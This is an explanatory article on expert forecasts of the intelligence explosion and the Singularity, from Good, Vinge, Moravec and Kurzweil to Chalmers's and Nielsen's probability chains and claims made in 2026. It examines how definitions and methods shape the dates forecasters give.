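# Expert forecasts of when an intelligence explosion or Singularity will occur

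## What does a date for the intelligence explosion refer to?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still, so that years of AI progress take months or less. The Singularity is an older and broader term for a break in history that greater-than-human intelligence would cause. Mathematicians, science fiction writers, philosophers, AI researchers and company heads have given dates for one or the other since the 1960s. Several executives say the Singularity began in 2026. Other forecasters give dates in the 2030s, the 2040s or the next century, and some expect it will never happen.

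This spread is partly due to disagreement about how fast AI will improve. It also arises because forecasters use the same name for different events and attach very different amounts of confidence to the years they give.

### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good. Alan Turing had already thought it probable in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and Good sketched a mechanism in 1959, as Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, records. The version that later writers quote is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has four steps:

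1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

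The first three steps hold more or less by definition. The fourth needs an argument, but Good wrote only that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It follows if machines get better at improving machines at least as fast as the task gets harder. If each new design brought a much smaller gain than the one before, the process would die out. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit now concerned with the risks of advanced AI, compared the requirement to a nuclear chain reaction, because each improvement has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

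The four steps don't imply a particular speed or year. They are consistent with a week between generations of machines or with a decade. Good therefore needed other grounds for his guess that such a machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

The definition in step 1 is also more demanding than the argument needs. It covers every intellectual activity, but step 3 relies only on the ability to design AI. A machine that wrote poor novels and gave bad legal advice could still start the loop if it designed AI better than people do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* restates the argument in this narrower form, starting from a machine that surpasses human skill at designing artificial intelligences. Many forecasters therefore now focus more on whether machines can do AI research than on whether they match people at everything.

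### Three senses of "Singularity"

In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of technical progress approaching a "singularity", by which he seems to have meant ordinary progress that keeps speeding up. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) narrowed the term. Its author, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity and thought that without it the world would get only a "glut of technical riches". The term's usage then broadened again, and by 2007 Yudkowsky counted three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

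In its strong form, the intelligence explosion school claims that Good's loop runs away and produces superintelligence before reaching physical limits, though not necessarily along a smooth curve. This process has a beginning, so a forecaster can date it directly. The forecaster still has to say whether the year marks the start of the loop or the arrival of superintelligence.

Yudkowsky calls Vinge's school the "event horizon". Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, since predicting a superhuman mind would take a mind at least as good. Yudkowsky wrote that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you must play at Deep Blue's level. Good had conceded something similar when he asked, about the machines that ultraintelligent machines would design,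 "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In this sense of "Singularity", a forecast can date only the arrival of the first mind smarter than a human, not the events that follow.

Accelerating change, the school of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, is the view that technological change speeds up further change, so people who expect the next fifty years to resemble the last fifty expect too little. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when a technology will arrive. Its proponents are the most comfortable giving dates, but the theory doesn't define a particular event to date, because an exponential curve grows at the same percentage rate everywhere and has no special point. A year read off such a curve is the year it crosses a threshold the forecaster chose, such as a computer matching a brain.

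Yudkowsky complained that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is someone who describes 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That person contradicts both the event horizon, which rules out such descriptions, and the intelligence explosion, in which progress would outpace the old trend. At best, a trend line can describe progress up to the explosion. In practice, writers blend the schools. A commenter on *FAI FAQ draft*, an explanatory text posted for feedback, noted that Kurzweil's Singularity gives AI a major role and comes close to Vinge's view on the limits of prediction.

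Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found that the researchers used "singularity", "takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" in much the same way.

The date given for the Singularity depends on what the word is taken to mean, as claims that it has already arrived show. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Elon Musk made this claim in January 2026 and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in July. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors that the world had entered the Singularity on 1 January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity only in its "foothills". Stripe's evidence was commercial. For example, the number of companies incorporating through one of its products had more than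 doubled. Such a jump may well be a sign of accelerating change, but it gives little indication of whether machines have begun to design better machines.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies' claims, objected in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined "Singularity". He tried several definitions: technological growth beyond human control, people merging with AI, a future nobody can foresee, and Good's machine that surpasses everyone. He judged that the world of 2026 met none of them.

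Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, defined the Singularity when he told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that it had begun. He meant that AI speeds up science and technology as a whole until people struggle to keep up (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). A month earlier he had co-signed *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues 2026), which treats the explosion as something that has not started and may not. The two positions are compatible because Clark's date refers to the pace of science in general, while the paper concerns the pace of AI development.

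### The chain of milestones

Most forecasts date one of four milestones, usually in this order:

- Human-level AI can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. Each survey words this differently.
- Automated AI research means that AI systems do the work of the people who develop AI.
- The intelligence explosion is the feedback loop that this automation might start.
- Superintelligence is, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

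Human-level AI would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, so Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) treat the two in separate claims. The first is that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. The second is that, if human-level AI is created, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. Superintelligence could also arrive gradually, without an explosion.

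The explosion could also begin before AI reaches human level. Chan and colleagues think that AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and gives a company that automates it a large competitive advantage. Machines might then still be worse than people at many jobs when the explosion began, so a date for human-level AI would come too late to serve as a warning.

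Each link also has looser and stricter versions. In their interviews, Field and colleagues counted a system as automating AI research if it could "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models" (the most advanced ones). They kept the wording broad to avoid leading participants, adapting it from a stricter definition that requires a system able to replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, so the looser milestone has arguably been reached. The stricter one has not, so a forecaster could defend either a past or a future date for the automation of AI research.

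Two people who name the same year may be forecasting different events. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists 2045 as Kurzweil's date for a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". The same list gives 2045 as the year by which the median respondent at a 2009 AI conference saw a 50% chance of superintelligence, assuming massive new funding. Only the second forecast comes with a stated probability and a condition.

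Two forecasters can give the same date but expect the explosion decades apart, because they are dating different events. Suppose one answers "2040", meaning human-level AI, and thinks an explosion would start twenty years later. Another also answers "2040", meaning superintelligence, and thinks the explosion would start two years before it. The first expects the explosion in 2060 and the second in 2038.

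### Two recent definitions of the explosion

Some ambiguity remains even when forecasters agree to date the explosion itself, because studies define it differently. Field and colleagues described it to their interviewees as AI developing more advanced AI, with each round faster and better than the last, so that capabilities grow exponentially. They said that past a certain point the process sustains itself and "no longer requires human intervention". Chan and colleagues define it as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress, "compressing advances that would otherwise take years ...".

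The first definition depends mainly on who does the work, and the second on how fast it goes. If a company handed all its AI research to AI systems, and progress merely held its present pace because new ideas had become harder to find, the process would be self-sustaining but would not compress years of progress into less time. It is unclear whether Field and colleagues would count this as an explosion, since a steady exponential has a constant doubling time, whereas rounds that keep getting faster would outpace it. If a few hundred people at a company still chose the research directions while AI systems did the rest, and three years' worth of advances arrived in three months, Chan and colleagues would call that an explosion. Under the first definition, it would not be one until the people became unnecessary.

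Chan and colleagues include a form of self-sustenance in their own account. They hold that an explosion driven by better software alone requires AI systems to be able to accelerate progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. People may still take part, as long as progress does not depend on adding more of them. The explosion in this sense therefore cannot come before acceleration becomes self-sustaining, and it may come later, since a speed-up takes time to build.

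The same authors concede in a note that "precisely operationalizing an intelligence explosion is tricky" and leave the task to future work. Their own phrase about turning years of advances into months covers both a speed-up of just over two times (two years in eleven months) and one of thirty times (five years in two months). The words "would otherwise take" also require a comparison with a world in which AI did not help, which nobody can observe. To detect the onset, they suggest tracking the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of improvement in algorithms. Both rise gradually, and much of the data is internal to the companies. Even afterwards, well-informed people could disagree by a year or more about when the explosion began.

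### The forms a forecast takes

The simplest forecasts give a single year, which could mean either the most likely year or the year by which the event has an even chance of happening. These differ when the event could come much later than expected but only a little earlier, as is usually the case for a technology that might take centuries. A "by" year, such as the 2060 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute attributes to Yudkowsky, gives a latest date but not how confident the forecaster is in it.

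A forecast is more exact when it gives the probability that the explosion will occur by a fixed year. The philosopher David Chalmers gave it a better than even chance of occurring by 2100, according to the same list. His 50% year therefore falls before 2100, but it could be 2040 or 2095.

Surveys often ask instead for the years by which the respondent thinks there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the event will have happened. Wider gaps between these years indicate more uncertainty. Someone who answers 2035, 2045 and 2060 has the same 50% year as someone who answers 2030, 2045 and 2200, but only the second person considers a very long delay a serious possibility.

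Many forecasts are also conditional, whether or not the condition is stated. A common condition is that AI development isn't slowed by events such as war, a regulatory halt or a collapse in funding. Dropping the condition makes the date later. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance of an explosion by 2040 if there is no slowdown and a 10% chance if there is one, and thinks a slowdown is 20% likely. The overall chance by 2040 is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%, so the unconditional 50% year is after 2040. A reader who compares this forecaster's conditional date with someone else's unconditional one may see a disagreement where there is none.

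"Never" is also a valid answer, and it limits how a survey can combine its replies. If three respondents answer 2030, 2045 and "never", the median is 2045, counting "never" as later than any year. The mean does not exist, because "never" is not a number. Leaving out the third respondent would give a mean of 2037.5, but it would ignore the sceptic's answer. Replacing "never" with the year 3000 would give a mean of about 2358, and replacing it with 10,000 would give about 4692, while the median would stay at 2045 in both cases. Surveys report medians for this reason. However, the median does not show how widely the answers vary. It would also be 2045 if the answers were 2044, 2045 and "never", or 2044, 2045 and 2046.

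## How did Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil arrive at their dates?

Most of the early dates come from one method. The forecaster estimates how much computing a human brain does, tracks how fast the price of computing falls, and finds the year when a machine as powerful as a brain becomes affordable. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec published calculations of this kind, and Vinge relied on the same hardware trend. A few others fitted curves to historical population or economic output and found that the curves reached infinity in a specific year.

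When computing power doubles at regular intervals, even a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power changes the forecast date fairly little. If matching the brain takes 1,000 times more computing power than expected, the date is about ten doublings later, or ten years if power doubles annually. An error in the doubling time can change the date more, and so can anything a thinking machine needs besides computing power.

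### Good and Vinge

Good's forecast came before this method and seems to have been a judgement rather than an extrapolation. He wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not that, within the twentieth century," someone would build an ultraintelligent machine. Two of his other predictions, about AI research and computer speed, don't imply a date for such a machine. Good (1962) had expected work on artificial intelligence to grow exponentially for about eight years, helped by faster computers and even more by better programming. In the 1965 paper, he thought computers would probably reach a pulse rate a million times the brain's, but that an ultraintelligent machine would still have to do many things in parallel.

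In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years". The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates in the body of the paper: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The event is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which he thought could happen in four ways: a superhuman computer, a network that "wakes up", people joined closely to computers, or biological improvement of the brain. He based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of hardware, on which the first three depend heavily.

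Vinge gave no formula for his range, but he described a 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's range fits just inside those dates. One minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally assume, in which case the gap could be as much as ten billionfold.

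If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows by a factor of 1,000 in 15 years and by a factor of ten billion in 50. The two minorities' estimates of the brain's computing power differed by a factor of ten million, but at that rate hardware would reach them only 35 years apart, in 2007 and 2042. Vinge didn't extend the trend that far. He thought that if the higher estimate was right, engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, and the Singularity might never come.

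He also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If hardware matched the brain only around 2030, those machines would therefore arrive after the end of his range. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) nevertheless kept the range. It called the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the relatively near future and judged that hardware was still on Moravec's schedule.

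### Moravec's retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina because it is a piece of the brain whose function researchers understand well, and because robot vision programs do a similar job. He measured computing in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The retina picks out edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
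2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.
4. Human-like machines make economic sense only when they cost less than people, say when their "brains" cost about $1,000.
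5. At the rate at which computing was getting cheaper in the late 1990s, machines of that power and price would appear in the 2020s.

Supercomputers in 1998 could already run at a few million MIPS, but Moravec thought nobody would use scarce equipment worth twenty million dollars to imitate one person. His date therefore depends on the price in step 4 as well as on his estimate of the brain's computing power.

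Moravec's date also depends on the pace in step 5. In his data, computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. A 100-MIPS machine, like the one that steered the experimental self-driving vehicle Navlab, had a millionth of the capacity he estimated for the brain, so matching the brain would take about twenty doublings. Counting from 1998, twenty doublings end in 2018 at the fastest of those rates and in 2038 at the slowest.

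Step 3, the boldest, assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that efficient programs can imitate whole groups of neurons. The estimate works out to only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which Moravec conceded is probably too few to simulate an actual neuron. He used chess as a check. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a whole brain. The match supports the estimate if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec found this plausible, but it is a guess. If the true share was one part in 3,000, the match would imply a brain about a hundred times more powerful than he estimated.

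His earlier figures had been lower. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec looked back over thirty years of his own estimates:

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second needed | Machine he had in mind | When it would exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹², from counting switching operations in the brain | A project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, costing a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
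| Late 1970s | The same | A supercomputer, given the effort that went into weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³, from the retina, scaled up by number of neurons | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴, from the retina, scaled up by volume | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's date moved from the 1980s to the 2020s mainly because the funding never came. He first gave up on an Apollo-style programme, then on an AI supercomputer, and instead waited for ordinary computers to become powerful enough. Between his last two estimates, he raised the computing power required tenfold and cut the budget tenfold, but the date hardly changed because computing prices had started to fall faster.

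These dates are all for hardware, and Moravec allowed more time for intelligence itself. He expected robots to reach human-scale intelligence "before 2050" (Moravec, 2003), and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute quotes him as predicting that AI will surpass human intelligence "well before 2050". The retina calculation can't be used to work out how long intelligence would lag behind hardware. For that, Moravec relied on his observation that AI programs had improved at the pace at which researchers got faster machines. Robots ran on about 1 MIPS for decades and achieved little, then began to drive long distances when 100 MIPS became available in the 1990s.

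Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought instead that the computers of the 1970s were already powerful enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. If he was right, trends in the price of computing can't be used to predict a date. Hanson (1998), an economist, asked why, if the power of the typical researcher's computer sets the pace, we shouldn't fire most researchers and give supercomputers to the few who remain. Moravec replied that the founders had dealt only with the conscious surface of thought, while most human skill is unconscious and needs enormous computing power and stored knowledge. That is a reason to think that powerful hardware is necessary, but it doesn't show that good programs will soon follow.

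### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil gives 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. He calculates the later date in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil 2005). He estimates that one brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and multiplies this by a rounded world population of ten billion. He then calculates how much new computing capacity the world will buy in a year for $1 trillion.

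| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Calculations per second that a year's spending buys | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| All human brains together | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Ratio of new machines to brains | 1 | 1 billion |

Kurzweil projects that the machines built in a single year in the early 2030s will match all human brains combined. He doesn't call this the Singularity because he doesn't think it would expand intelligence profoundly enough. He chooses the mid-2040s instead, when he expects one year's new machines to exceed humanity a billionfold, which he does consider profound. His arithmetic doesn't determine that threshold, and someone who considered a thousandfold excess profound would get an earlier date from the same table.

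The growth rate deserves more scrutiny than the threshold. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 takes thirty doublings. To get there between 2032 and 2045, price-performance would have to double about every five months, but Kurzweil wrote that it was doubling every year at the time of his book. At that rate, starting from 2032, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ calculations per second until 2062.

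Kurzweil's answer to this is that the pace itself speeds up. In the essay that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes, he claims "exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth". His figures don't quite follow that rule. In the book, he also expects $1,000 to buy 10⁴² calculations per second by 2080. That is 53 doublings in the 35 years after 2045, or one every eight months, so growth would be fastest just before the Singularity and slower after it.

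Errors in estimating the brain's computing power matter less. Kurzweil's upper estimate, which covers detail inside each neuron, is 10¹⁹ calculations per second. Using it would delay the billionfold excess by ten doublings, or about four years at the fast growth rate he projects.

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast requires neuroscience to keep pace with computing. The publisher's description of his 2024 book traces the forecast to his books of 1999 and 2005. He expected enough hardware to emulate a brain by 2025, but called hardware "necessary but not sufficient". The software would come from reverse-engineering the brain. Better scanners would show how each region works, researchers would model the regions one at a time, and programmers would turn the models into algorithms.

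Kurzweil's 2045 is the year in which he expects the total stock of machine intelligence, which he thinks people will merge with, to dwarf biological intelligence. He expects machines to reach human level in 2029, and thinks a machine that does so will "necessarily soar past it" because it can copy its knowledge to other machines and never tires. By this reasoning, a machine would first outthink a person soon after 2029. Someone who shared his 2029 date and believed in Good's feedback loop could expect an intelligence explosion well before 2045.

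Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2025, he again described the merger he expects, in which molecule-sized robots link brains to computers in the 2030s.

### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the 2045 date in *The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2011). They allowed that a singularity might eventually happen but thought it would be "a very long time coming". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software must come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. They expected none of these to succeed by 2045.

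Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. Understanding doesn't improve on a regular schedule as chips do, because each discovery about a complicated natural system tends to uncover further complications. In the passage that The Dish quotes, they observe that neuroscientists find more variation the more closely they look, so understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". They also complained that existing AI programs did one narrow job well but failed outside it, a problem that faster machines would not fix.

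Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book he was criticising. The complaint is partly fair, since the book concedes that hardware is not enough and spends a long chapter on software. Kurzweil's main reply to the complexity brake was that the genome contains too little information to specify each of the brain's trillions of connections individually. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, most of them repetitive. Compressed, it comes to between 30 and 100 million bytes, and only about half of that describes the brain, which is less than the size of a word processor. He concluded that the genome must instead describe a few patterns that are repeated as the brain grows. For example, it specifies the wiring of the cerebellum once, and the growing brain copies that wiring billions of times.

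Kurzweil also argued that software was improving. He cited a planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000.

Allen and Greaves dispute the premise that software will arrive in time to use the projected hardware, but they don't challenge the hardware projection itself. Their objection applies directly to Kurzweil's 2029 date, which is a forecast of working human-level AI. It also applies to his 2045 date, because 10³⁵ calculations per second amount to intelligence only if someone knows which calculations to run.

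The genome argument counters the claim that the brain is too intricate to describe, but not the claim that it is hard to figure out. Even a short description can take a very long time to find or understand. Biologists have had the text of the human genome since 2003 and still can't read the brain's design from it. Kurzweil himself says that experience increases the brain's information to about a billion times that in the genome. The planning problem shows that algorithms can improve very fast when everyone knows what a correct answer looks like, but in 2011 nobody could specify general intelligence that precisely.

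Kurzweil and his critics Allen and Greaves argued mostly about neuroscience, but engineers built the AI systems of the 2020s by training large artificial neural networks on text and other data, without any detailed understanding of the brain. This approach is closest to building an equivalent from scratch, which Allen and Greaves had considered unpromising. Its success weakens their case, because slow progress in neuroscience need not slow AI. If human-level AI does arrive by 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, it will not have come by the route on which he based his forecast.

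### Curves that reach infinity

An exponential curve never becomes infinite, so a forecaster who uses one has to choose a threshold and calculate when the curve will reach it. A hyperbolic curve becomes infinite at a specific date because its growth rate rises in proportion to its size, making each doubling take half as long as the one before. If a population doubles in 40 years, then in 20, then in 10, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 80 years. If the yearly increase is N²/C, where N is the population and C is a constant, then N = C/(T − t), which grows without limit as the year t approaches the date T.

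A growth curve reaches infinity at a finite date only if its doubling times shrink fast enough. If successive doublings took 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, their total time would grow without limit and the curve would never reach infinity. Kurzweil's claim of exponential growth in the growth rate describes a curve of this slower kind, so he had to choose a threshold to date the Singularity.

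The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a near-perfect hyperbola to about two thousand years of population estimates. Their paper appeared in *Science* in 1960 under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". The formula was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The decimal .87 gives the day in November, but the estimate was uncertain by about five and a half years either way, so the exact day was partly a joke. The curve itself rested on a serious argument that people who communicate can cooperate against nature, so a larger population finds better ways to support itself and grows faster.

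| Year | Formula (billions) | United Nations estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The formula predicted world population well for three decades, with the real figure if anything slightly higher. The two diverged in the 1990s, but the formula's central assumption, that more knowledge means faster population growth, had failed long before. Population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. Technology kept improving, but richer and better-educated people chose to have fewer children. A hyperbola can therefore fit past data well even though the feedback behind it has stopped. Even if fertility had not fallen, the curve had to fail before 2026, because in its last years it requires the population to double faster than children can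 grow up.

David Roodman, an economist then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, returned to the idea in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He modeled the value of everything the world produces in a year instead of population, using estimates going back to 10,000 BCE. Output can feed back on itself in more ways than population can, because a richer world can pay for more machines, education and research as well as more people. Roodman also included random shocks, so the model gives a range of possible dates for when output becomes infinite. The median is 2047.

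Roodman took his model's prediction of infinite output, which is physically impossible, as a sign that an economy with this kind of feedback is unstable and could speed up dramatically before it meets some limit. The model's median date is close to Kurzweil's 2045, but the agreement is weak support for either date because the model doesn't include brains, chips or AI.

Roodman's curve also shares a weakness with von Foerster's. World output has grown more slowly since about 1970 than the longer history would suggest, probably in part because population growth slowed. AI could restore the lost feedback if machines did the work of people, since a richer economy can buy machines much faster than it can raise workers. The date would then depend on when machines can replace human workers, including researchers, and the history of world output provides no evidence of when that will happen.

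## What odds did philosophers and other scientists give?

Forecasts based on hardware trends give a year but no probability. Other writers estimated odds by breaking the prediction into steps and judging how likely each step was. Readers mostly find these figures in a list in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, which was last updated in 2013 and misstates some of them.

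It has eleven entries under the question "When will an intelligence explosion happen?", and most of them forecast something else. Kurzweil's entry is for a transformation of human capability, and Moravec's is for AI surpassing people. The entry for Justin Rattner of Intel is about humans and machines merging. Four more give the results of surveys about human-level AI or superintelligence. That leaves four entries on the explosion itself:

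- Eliezer Yudkowsky expects it by 2060.
- David Chalmers gives it a better than even chance by 2100.
- The physicist Michael Nielsen gives it between 0.2% and about 70% by 2100.
- The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter think it may happen, but probably not this century.

In the original sources, Chalmers and Nielsen were talking about different events. A reader of *Singularity FAQ*, an earlier version posted for comment, had complained that Kurzweil's 2045 and Yudkowsky's 2060 had little to do with each other. The reply was "Fixed", but the 2013 version still mixes forecasts of different events.

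### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote Good's argument so that opponents would have to say which premise they reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

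1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers kept the term narrow because a broad definition would reduce the conclusion to "there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it", which is nearly empty. If AI+ turned out to be unable to design anything better than itself, that would not count as a defeater, and the argument would be wrong.

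Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion allows a few centuries in all. He thought "within years" would be reasonable for the second and third premises, but he preferred a cautious claim that was still interesting.

Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The physicist Roger Penrose argues that no computer can reproduce human thought, because the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build machines that use those processes too.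 The philosopher John Searle objects that a simulated brain might not have a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine that only appeared superintelligent would change the world just as much.

The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Some methods can't go further than the human level. Simulating a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent, and having children produces human-level intelligence, but practice doesn't make the results more intelligent. But a program, a learning algorithm or a process of artificial evolution can usually be improved, and Chalmers expects one of these either to produce the first AI or to follow soon after it.

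The third premise is the most contestable. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its creator, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if returns diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines never get more than about 21% above the starting point, however many generations follow.

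Some critics deny that "intelligence" is one measurable thing. Chalmers answers that a single self-improving skill such as programming would be enough for an intelligence explosion, provided the abilities people care about rise with it. Scientific ability might rise with it, for example, but wisdom might not.

Chalmers's figures for timing are personal judgements. He thought software was the main bottleneck, so he put little weight on hardware trends. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades (before about 2040), but his credence that it would come before 2100 was "somewhere over one-half".

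The Institute's list applies that credence to the intelligence explosion, which also depends on the other two premises. If Chalmers gave human-level AI by 2100 a 55% chance and each of the other premises 90%, the probability that superintelligence would follow is 0.55 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 45%. The probability of superintelligence by 2100 would be lower, because each step after human-level AI could take decades. His stated view is therefore compatible with odds below one half for an explosion this century.

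### Nielsen's multiplication

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, attached numbers to a similar chain, which he took from Vinge:

- A: People build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- B: Those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence until they far exceed ours.
- C: The world changes beyond recognition. This is the Singularity.

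If C requires B and B requires A, then

p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B)

Nielsen asked which values a reasonable person could hold, rather than arguing for particular ones, at a time when even leading experts understood neither the brain nor machine intelligence well. He thought nobody knew enough to put p(A) at 1%, which would require knowing why human-level AI is nearly impossible, or at 99%, which would require knowing that no serious obstacle lies ahead. He also warned that people tend to be overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who were 100% certain that they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

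He therefore set outer limits for each step, and narrower limits for people with moderate views:

| | Extreme sceptic | Moderate sceptic | Moderate enthusiast | Extreme enthusiast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(A) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| p(B given A) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| p(C given B) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Product, p(C) | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.512 | 0.729 |

The outer columns give 0.2% and 73%, and the inner ones about 1% and 51%.

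The Institute's entry makes three mistakes. It presents the outer range as Nielsen's own estimate. It ends the period in 2100, although a hundred years from January 2011 runs to 2111. And it applies the range to the intelligence explosion, which is step B. Nielsen's limits for the explosion come from the first two rows alone, and run from 1% (0.1 × 0.1) to 81% (0.9 × 0.9).

The extreme enthusiast's answer is about 365 times the extreme sceptic's, although they differ by at most a factor of nine on any one step, because the differences multiply across the three steps (9 × 9 × 4.5). The range is too wide to be useful as a forecast, but it gives people a reason not to dismiss the subject. Even the sceptic's 0.2%, which requires being very pessimistic at all three steps, is one chance in 500, and that is still a serious possibility for an event of this size. Nielsen concluded that anyone who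 goes much lower needs a specific argument for why the Singularity won't happen.

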